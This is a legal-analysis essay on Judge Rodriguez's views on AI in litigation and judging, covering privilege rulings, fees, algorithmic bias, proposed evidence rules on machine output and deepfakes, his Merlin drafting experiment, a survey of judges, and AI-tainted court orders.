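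Courts still disagree about material that a represented client prepares alone. The civil rule that Patti applied protects documents prepared "by another party or its representative", which appears to cover a client's own notes. Rakoff rejected the reasoning of *Shih v. Petal Card*, an earlier ruling from his own district that protected such material in a civil case. His emphasis on the lawyer's thinking would leave many clients' private notes unprotected, whether or not they used AI to write them. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls this part of *Heppner* surprising.

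Later decisions seem closer to Patti's view. In *Morgan*, Dominguez Braswell protected the work that another plaintiff without a lawyer had done with AI to prepare his case. But she ordered him to name the tool. *A Third Court Addresses AI Privilege and Protective Order Issues* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the defendant needed to know whether its confidential documents were at risk. Amiram Gil (2026) reports in the Israeli newspaper *Globes* that a Texas court has protected a party's consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute. These are all trial court decisions, and none binds the others. A lawyer whose client is under investigation would be wise to assume that *Heppner* applies and warn the client early. Rodriguez did not discuss this precaution.

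### Supervision and fees

Rodriguez left open whether an AI tool is like a nonlawyer whom a lawyer must supervise. Model Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that paralegals and other helpers act consistently with the lawyer's own duties. If the rule covers software, a firm may need training and checking procedures in place before anything goes wrong.

The Texas committee compared AI to "inexperienced or overconfident nonlawyer assistants" and cited the state's version of the rule, but only as an analogy. The ABA is more concrete, saying that managers must set clear policies on AI and supervise the people who use it, and that lawyers should vet an AI provider much as they would any outside service. It had already changed "assistants" in the rule's title to "assistance" in 2012 to cover such services. Because the duty falls on the firm's management and on each user,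 it hardly matters in practice whether the software itself counts as an assistant.

Opinion 705 lists competence and candor among the rules that a failure to verify AI output "can implicate". Competence fits better, because the candor rule covers only knowing falsehoods. The committee thought that competence "almost certainly does not require" lawyers to use generative AI at present, but that they should not avoid technology that could save their clients significant money. Rodriguez had likewise let lawyers decide when and whether to adopt it, provided they understood the risks.

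Rodriguez asked what fee is reasonable when a lawyer uses AI, and whether a firm can charge for its investment in the technology. Both ethics opinions give the same basic answer for hourly work. If a memo used to take ten hours and now takes two, including checking the output, the lawyer bills two hours. A lawyer who pays a provider for each use may pass on the actual cost if the client agrees, as with Westlaw searches, but may not add a profit.

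The ABA went further on flat fees, writing that charging the same flat fee may be unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* welcomes much of the opinion but argues that it "misfires" on fees. There is a good case against the ABA's position. A lawyer who quotes a flat fee accepts a loss if the job runs long in exchange for the chance of a gain if it runs short. If lawyers must give up that gain, they have little financial reason to buy AI software, whether they bill by the hour or charge a flat fee. But a client who does not know that a task now takes minutes cannot easily bargain over the price. The Texas committee did not address flat fees.

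### Bias and advice that is only advice

A model can reproduce the prejudice in past decisions without any direct information about race. In segregated areas, a zip code reveals a lot about a person's race, and an arrest record may partly reflect where the police patrol. Rodriguez called such variables proxies and advised lawyers to ask about them. He was more worried about software for hiring, bail and sentencing than about chatbots.

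AI discrimination can come from explicit programming as well as from training data. Rodriguez cites a settlement between the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and an employer whose software rejected older job applicants. The agency had alleged that the employer programmed explicit age limits into the software. A simple test with applicants of different ages would have found the problem, but an audit of training data would not have. Rodriguez also describes New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias within a year before they use them.

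Rodriguez noted the ABA's suggestion that using a biased tool might violate Model Rule 8.4, which forbids discriminatory conduct, but he was unsure whether mere use would be enough. The rule covers conduct that a lawyer "knows or reasonably should know" is discriminatory, so a lawyer who had no reason to suspect the tool was biased would probably not violate the rule, while one who ignored published evidence of bias might. Texas has not adopted this provision. Its rule covers only willful displays of bias in connection with court proceedings, and Opinion 705 does not discuss discrimination.

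The standard example of alleged bias in criminal justice is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Rodriguez cites a 2016 analysis by the news organization ProPublica of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true, because when recorded rates of reoffending differ between groups, an imperfect score that means the same thing for each group will generally have different error rates for them. A court that asks whether a vendor has dealt with bias therefore also needs to ask which kind of bias the vendor addressed.

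Rodriguez recommended that bail and sentencing tools provide only a "nonbinding recommendation". In the same passage, he relied on an experiment reported in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), by Hammaad Adam and colleagues. The researchers recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline about men in mental health emergencies and, for each one, decided whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers randomly varied the men's race and religion.

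One group of participants received no AI advice and treated the men alike. The others saw advice from either a biased or an unbiased model. The advice was either prescriptive, telling participants what to do, or descriptive, only flagging a risk of violence and leaving the decision to them. With prescriptive advice from the biased model, both clinicians and laypeople chose the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Descriptive advice from the biased model did not have this effect.

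This result does not support Rodriguez's recommendation very well, because the prescriptive advice swayed participants even though they were free to ignore it. The study suggests that a tool should describe a risk without recommending an action, which is a different safeguard from making the recommendation nonbinding. A COMPAS score of "high risk" is closer to a description, while a bail tool that recommends detention gives prescriptive advice. The experiment did not test judges, and the effect on them could be smaller because they have more time than someone answering an emergency call and must often give reasons and hear from both sides.

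### *Loomis* and the Houston teachers

Rodriguez wrote that courts were split on secret algorithms. He contrasted *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision, with a 2017 federal decision about teachers in Houston, and preferred the federal one.

Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the trial judge mentioned the rating when ruling out probation. Loomis could see the scores and check the answers and public records behind them, but the company would not reveal how it weighted each factor. The Wisconsin court found no violation of due process because the judge had independent reasons for the sentence. It also required future reports to include written warnings about the limits of COMPAS and barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

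The Houston school district used a private company's formula to estimate teachers' effect on students' test scores, and used the resulting ratings in decisions about dismissal. The teachers could not get the algorithms and data they needed to verify their ratings. The judge in their lawsuit found that this posed a realistic threat to their protected interest in their jobs, and allowed the due process claim to go to trial.

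These decisions conflict less than Rodriguez suggests. In Wisconsin the score was one consideration among several, while in Houston it could lead to a teacher's dismissal. The Wisconsin ruling was also a final decision on a sentence, whereas the Houston judge decided only that the teachers' claim could proceed. The decisions are still in some tension over how much a person must be able to check. The Wisconsin court was satisfied that Loomis could verify the inputs, but the Houston judge thought the teachers needed enough information to verify the result.

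A preference for disclosing the algorithm does not follow from the Houston case either. The judge wrote that the proper remedy for an unconstitutional use of secret scores was to overturn the policy and leave the company's trade secrets intact. Both cases also concern what the government owes someone it punishes or dismisses, not when a party may put AI output before a jury, which was the subject of Rodriguez's passage.

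Rodriguez's own account of neural networks provides another reason for doubt. An expert who could read a scoring formula such as COMPAS might understand it, but he quotes a science writer who says that nobody can understand a large language model's decisions by examining its internal numbers. An opposing expert would usually learn more about such a model by running it on cases with known answers. The test would have to use the version that produced the evidence because, as Rodriguez notes, an updated model may behave differently.

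Recent disputes have also concerned how people used an AI system. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a federal decision about an expert witness whose team had used AI prompts to choose the documents she reviewed. The judge held that the prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, and the civil discovery rules require a party to disclose that basis. Nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts. The ruling is compatible with *Warner* because a testifying expert must explain how she reached her conclusions, while a litigant preparing a case need not.

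### Machine output and deepfakes

Rodriguez thought the existing Federal Rules of Evidence "may be flexible enough" for AI-created evidence. He expected judges to hold pretrial hearings on whether a system measured what it was supposed to measure, and wanted schedules to leave time for them. Judges would apply Rule 702, which requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and the Supreme Court's *Daubert* factors, such as error rates and testing. They could also exclude evidence under Rule 403 if its power to mislead substantially outweighed its value.

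This plan has a gap because Rule 702 applies to the testimony of witnesses. A party could offer a program's estimate of a car's speed through an employee who only pressed the button. The employee gives no expert opinion, and the program cannot testify or be cross-examined. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close the gap by applying Rule 702's reliability standards to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human witness would fall under Rule 702. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments.

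The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to seek public comment on the proposal, with the Justice Department opposed. The judiciary published it that August, and it was still only a proposal when comments closed on February 16, 2026. On the normal schedule, it could take effect no earlier than December 1, 2027, and only if the Supreme Court approved it and Congress did not object.

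Supporters argue that a party should not be able to avoid the test for experts by leaving the expert out. The Justice Department considered existing rules sufficient, much as Rodriguez did in 2023. Other critics fear that the rule would encourage parties to offer machine output without an expert, or that judges would struggle to distinguish complex systems from simple instruments. The argument for the rule seems stronger, at least for systems that draw conclusions. The rule would require the reliability review that Rodriguez already assumed judges would conduct.

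Rule 707 would not cover deepfakes, which are fabricated or altered recordings presented as real, because the dispute there is over whether the event happened. Under Rule 901, a party generally needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item authentic, and a witness who recognizes the voice on a recording may be enough. That standard is easy to meet if anyone can clone a voice. Rodriguez predicted costly disputes between experts. He also quoted Pfefferkorn's warning that parties would dismiss genuine recordings as fakes and that jurors might come to expect technical proof for every video.

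The advisory committee has drafted Rule 901(c) to address both dangers. A party who called an item a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication, so a bare accusation would not trigger an inquiry. The side offering the item would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. In May 2025 the committee decided to hold the draft in reserve rather than publish it for comment. Courts had seen few deepfakes, and the committee expected existing rules to be adequate. The argument for acting sooner is that amending a federal rule takes about three years, and jurors may find it hard to disregard a convincing video.

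An early case somewhat supports the committee's patience. In September 2025 a California state judge dismissed *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. She needed no special rule, but the video was crude enough for her to notice the witness's unnatural expression and looping movements.

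## Judges' own use of AI

In his 2023 article, Rodriguez briefly advised that judges and law clerks "should be cautious" about using generative AI to reach decisions and draft opinions. He mentioned two foreign judges who had consulted ChatGPT. One, in Colombia, asked whether an autistic child was exempt from paying for therapy, and the other, in India, asked about the case law on bail for cruel assaults. Rodriguez thought American state judges without law clerks might be tempted to do the same.

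Rodriguez wrote that a judge who relied solely on AI without checking its output could arguably violate Canon 1 of the ABA's Model Code of Judicial Conduct, which concerns the integrity and independence of the judiciary. He also called the code "remarkably silent" about impartiality and integrity and suggested that states consider amending it. That description is wrong as written, because Canon 1 names both principles, but he presumably meant that the code does not explain how they apply to AI. Canon 2, which requires judges to work competently and diligently, seems a better fit for an unchecked AI ruling.

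These codes matter because people generally cannot sue a judge for damages over a ruling. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026) reports a decision that applied this immunity to an order allegedly based entirely on AI. People can still appeal or file disciplinary complaints.

Rodriguez doubted that American courts would want "smart courts" like those in some Chinese cities, where, by his account, software writes the pleadings, estimates the risks of the lawsuit and issues a judgment online. He granted that computers are consistent and do not get tired, but feared they might not explain their decisions or allow for mercy. He also asked the Federal Judicial Center, which trains federal judges, to consider offering more training on AI.

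### The election case

Rodriguez then tried AI on one of his own cases. In *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, advocacy groups, voters and an election official challenged about two dozen provisions of S.B. 1, a 2021 Texas election law. There was no jury, so Rodriguez had to write findings of fact, his statement of what the evidence proved. The record included about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. He described the experiment in *Judging AI* (2025), an article for *Judicature*.

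At first, Judge Rodriguez only needed a better way to search, because the court's filing system relies on keywords and cannot search many scanned documents. Merlin, an electronic discovery company, agreed to help. After the court's IT department vetted Merlin's security, Rodriguez's staff uploaded about a thousand documents and used the company's software to find exhibits and testimony.

He also compared Merlin's summaries with those of his clerks and interns. By a common estimate, an experienced lawyer or paralegal needs an hour to summarize 25 pages of testimony, or 200 hours for the whole transcript. His staff took much longer. Merlin, which uses retrieval-augmented generation, summarized the testimony on curbside voting (voting from a car outside the polling place) within seconds. Rodriguez found its answer slightly more general than an intern's and used it as a starting point for locating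 evidence. He would have preferred to include the intern's version in an opinion.

The summaries also differed in a way that Rodriguez does not discuss. The intern reported that curbside voting could take 45 minutes or more. Merlin's answer was much longer and digressed into drive-through voting, but it left out the time. The comparison was not quite fair, because the intern summarized one witness and Merlin drew on several. Still, a judge who read only Merlin's answer would not have learned about the delay.

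### Two attempts at findings of fact

For the drafting test, Rodriguez chose the plaintiffs' claim that section 7.04 of the law, which restricts paid canvassing in the presence of mail ballots, violated their freedom of speech. His first prompt asked for a full legal opinion, including the history of the case, the effect of the restriction, the plaintiffs' standing (their right to bring the claim) and the merits. Merlin used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 1,685 summaries covering all the documents and then an answer based on them.

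The answer was 12 pages long, but only two or three were relevant. It discussed other parts of S.B. 1 and parties whom the court had already dismissed. The passage on standing listed general kinds of harm without determining which plaintiffs could challenge this restriction. Rodriguez traced the problem to the trial testimony. Lawyers do not name the legal theory behind each question they ask, and many witnesses had spoken about several provisions at once. The model therefore had to make legal connections that nobody had stated at trial.

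In the second prompt, Rodriguez made those connections himself. He named the relevant parties, set out five topics and requested as many citations to testimony as possible. He asked only for facts because Merlin had no legal database. The answer was 10 pages long and much more specific. It described how a teachers' union had cut back its canvassing and switched to texts, letters and phone calls, and how a state official had acknowledged needing more research to say whether a gift bag or a meal counted as compensation. Rodriguez called the results "impressive".

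Some of the improvement came from telling the model what to find. In the new prompt, Rodriguez asked for conclusions "showing how Section 7.04 has limited" the plaintiffs' speech, and for examples of witnesses' confusion about the law. He did not ask for evidence that the groups had carried on as before, or that anyone had understood the law. He wrote that he was testing whether the model could act as a jury, but a jury has to choose between competing accounts, and he had largely made that choice in the prompt. The test showed that the model could gather evidence for a conclusion the judge had already reached, which is useful but much easier than weighing the evidence.

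Rodriguez also suspected that the amount of briefing had influenced the first answer. The plaintiffs argued for strict scrutiny, a test that few restrictions on speech survive, and filed more briefs than the state, which proposed a more lenient standard for election laws. The model applied strict scrutiny, as Rodriguez had. His explanation is plausible, since a position repeated in many briefs makes up more of the model's input. But the model may also have associated restrictions on political speech with strict scrutiny from its training. Rodriguez could have tested his explanation by running the prompt again with the same number of briefs from each side.

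He ran both prompts only after publishing his ruling on the claim, and he did not upload the ruling, so the model could not copy it. But the experiment covers one case, and the only grader was the judge who wrote the real findings. He did not report how many errors the second answer contained or what it missed. The experiment also tested a 2024 model, and current models are much stronger.

Rodriguez tested a second product, Clearbrief, which works inside Microsoft Word and scores how well a cited source supports a sentence. His chambers use it to prepare timelines, check lawyers' briefs and review his draft opinions before publication. Checking a draft is probably the safest use he describes, because a false alarm wastes a few minutes and a missed error leaves the draft no worse, provided the staff still check as carefully as before.

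### From testing to drafting

In February 2025, Rodriguez, four other judges and Maura Grossman published guidelines for judges and their staff in the Sedona Conference's journal. They wrote that judicial authority belongs to judges alone and that people must verify everything AI produces. Within those limits, they accepted AI for tasks such as summarizing filings, building timelines and drafting routine administrative orders.

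Later that year, in *Judicature*, Rodriguez was stricter about his own work. He wrote that he "did not (and will not currently)" use generative AI to draft orders or findings that he filed in a case. He warned that AI might be inaccurate, and that a judge might become anchored to its answer or accept it because it matched what the judge already believed.

By spring 2026 Rodriguez had changed his practice. Wu (2026) reports in the *Washington Post* article *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* that he sometimes uses AI to draft a ruling after he has decided the case, in areas of law he knows especially well. Wu is paraphrasing him here, but the account is specific enough to leave little doubt that he does this. He also uses AI to prepare timelines, suggest questions for hearings and look for weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. "I'm not strictly relying on an AI tool,"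 he told Wu.

Deciding first is a sensible precaution against anchoring, and a judge who knows the law well is more likely to notice a mistake. Neither protects much against the other bias Rodriguez described, because judges would be inclined to accept a fluent draft that supports their decision. Writing can also show a judge that a decision is wrong, when the reasons turn out not to support it. A judge who asks a model to justify a result may lose that warning, because the model will usually produce a justification.

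*What Role Should AI Play In Judging?* (2026), a post on the legal blog Simple Justice, focuses more on the risks in the preparation. It argues that fake citations are the easiest errors to catch, and that a summary can look fine while missing a detail that decides the case. Rodriguez told Wu that in an age discrimination case, he would upload all the evidence and ask AI to identify statements that appear discriminatory. If AI missed one and the employer had asked him to rule without a trial, he could end a case that should have gone to a jury. The plaintiff's lawyer would normally point out the remark, but a plaintiff without a lawyer might not know to do so.

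Responding to such worries in *Judicature*, Rodriguez points out that careless judges can already copy the winning side's brief without AI. But the losing side has usually seen that brief and had a chance to respond to it. If AI introduces a mistake into a ruling, neither side has a chance to correct it before the judge issues the ruling.

### How many judges use AI

Rodriguez also co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey of federal judges. In December 2025, the researchers emailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 judges from a population of 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, and 112 replied. Of those who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily.

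The higher figure depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked what judges used AI for, 51% said they did not use it in their work, including 15 judges who had just reported using one of the tools. Some of those 15 may have used a tool so rarely that they did not count it. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30%. Only two of the 110 judges who answered this question used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases, so Rodriguez's current practice appears rare.

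The larger problem is that 390 judges did not reply. The researchers give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but that covers only chance variation in a random sample, not differences between the judges who answered and those who did not. If none of the 390 had used AI, the share for the whole sample would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. The true share is surely well inside that range, but it is hard to say even whether the survey's figure is too high or too low. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, while some who use it may have preferred not to admit it. Only six appeals judges replied, too few for any conclusion about their courts.

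Of the respondents, 45.5% said that court administrators had not provided any AI training, and 15.7% were not sure. About three quarters of those who remembered being offered training had attended. Many judges evidently still had not received the training Rodriguez requested in 2023. He has since helped found the Judicial AI Consortium with Maritza Dominguez Braswell, the magistrate judge in *Morgan*, and Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeals judge. On the Texas Appellate Law Podcast, Schlegel described it as a forum where judges can "ask stupid questions" and compare how they use AI.

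Some of the judges' comments give reason for caution about Rodriguez's methods. One judge had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. Another wrote that when a clerk tested AI on a legal memo, 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake.

### Two faulty orders

Two federal judges had already issued rulings with errors of this kind. On July 20, 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programs in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026) describes in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* an order that named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, attributed phrases to the law that it did not contain, and cited declarations from four people who did not appear in the record. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued the other faulty ruling, in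 a securities lawsuit. Both judges withdrew their rulings after lawyers pointed out the errors. Wingate blamed a law clerk's use of the AI tool Perplexity, and Neals blamed an intern's use of AI. Murph (2026) reports in *Guardrails First* that both said the drafts had skipped their chambers' usual review.

These failures fit Rodriguez's 2023 warning about unverified output, and by themselves they are not evidence against a judge who checks a draft carefully. But Wingate's replacement order, backdated to July 20, still cited a case that does not exist, even though his chambers knew by then that the original contained false material.

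A judge's mistake can also do more damage than a lawyer's. An opponent or the court may catch a fake citation in a brief before anyone relies on it, but an order takes effect at once. Schlegel has pointed out that an appeals court's error could become precedent.

Neals responded by banning generative AI from research and drafting in his chambers. Rodriguez would leave such choices to each judge, partly because the judge bears the risk to his own reputation and record on appeal. But the parties also bear a risk, which weakens this argument. In the Mississippi case, the Fifth Circuit vacated Wingate's later injunction on October 22, 2026, and ordered the case reassigned to another judge. It did not sanction Wingate, but the parties, who had done nothing wrong, must continue before a new judge more than a year after the first order.

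### Judge Jones's footnote

The Fifth Circuit had criticized Rodriguez himself eight months earlier. In *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott* (February 12, 2026), Judge Edith Jones reviewed his ruling on the canvassing restriction, the provision he had used to test Merlin. Rodriguez had found it unconstitutionally vague and an invalid restriction on political speech, and had barred state officials from enforcing it. Jones reversed his ruling because she found his examples of possible prosecutions, such as one for giving a volunteer a glass of water, too hypothetical to justify striking down the provision before Texas had enforced it. She also held that the injunction violated the state officials' immunity from suit.

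"Shoddy hypothetical analysis is not what our federalist system requires," Jones wrote. In a footnote to that sentence, she cited a January 2026 interview in which Rodriguez told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had used AI "as an adjunct to his work" on a Texas election case. "Whether it was this case is uncertain," she added. She then quoted Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned Wingate and Neals about their orders, to say that AI must not replace legal judgment. The footnote's placement invites the reader to connect AI with the "shoddy" analysis, though Jones does not directly accuse Rodriguez of letting AI decide the case.

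Two lawyers and commentators objected to the Fifth Circuit's footnote. David Horrigan, in *A Curious Footnote Misses the Point on Judicial Use of AI*, read it as insinuating that Rodriguez might have outsourced his judgment. Horrigan disclosed that he and Rodriguez had guest-taught each other's classes, according to eDiscovery Today's *David Horrigan Highlights the Erroneous Thinking of a Luddite Judge* (2026). Patrick Zeller, general counsel at the AI security company JetStream, argued from the timing of Rodriguez's AI use in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI*. The *Journal* had reported that Rodriguez and his clerks spent 10 months on the ruling and that he ran the evidence through AI afterwards, out of curiosity.

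They are right about the drafting. Jones could have resolved her uncertainty by reading *Judicature*, where Rodriguez names the case and says he ran the prompts after publishing the ruling. Earlier reporting supports him. beSpacific's *Law Clerk vs. AI?*, a repost of a Bloomberg Law story apparently from mid-2024, says that only the human work would enter the court record. Merlin's search software helped his staff find evidence, so the word "adjunct" is fair in a broad sense. But Jones reversed him because she disagreed with his legal analysis, which was his own, and none of her reasons depends on AI.

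Her wider concern is about public trust, which the order of events does not resolve. She wrote that the public must not "perceive that federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools". She cited no evidence of what the public thinks, but the worry is reasonable and some supporters of judicial AI share it. Amy Cyphert, a law professor at West Virginia University, told Axios in *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) that AI could be very valuable to federal courts but could also undermine confidence that is already at a historic low. In the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*, Schlegel accepts AI for proofreading and editing opinions but not for making decisions, and he considers a human decision "part of the social contract".

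The concern became harder to dismiss less than two months after the footnote, when the *Post* reported that Rodriguez now drafts some rulings with AI. A losing party who reads such a ruling cannot tell which reasons persuaded the judge and which came from the software. Courts have long accepted that law clerks draft rulings, but a judge can ask a clerk why a sentence is there and expect an answer based on the clerk's actual work.

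Disclosure would help, and the argument for it is stronger for judges than for lawyers. Rodriguez opposed disclosure orders because lawyers already have a duty of accuracy, which a court can enforce before it relies on a brief. But nobody outside a judge's chambers checks a ruling before it takes effect. Jones's footnote may discourage judges from disclosing their use of AI. She drew on an interview that Rodriguez gave voluntarily, and a judge who uses AI without telling anyone is unlikely to be the subject of a similar footnote.
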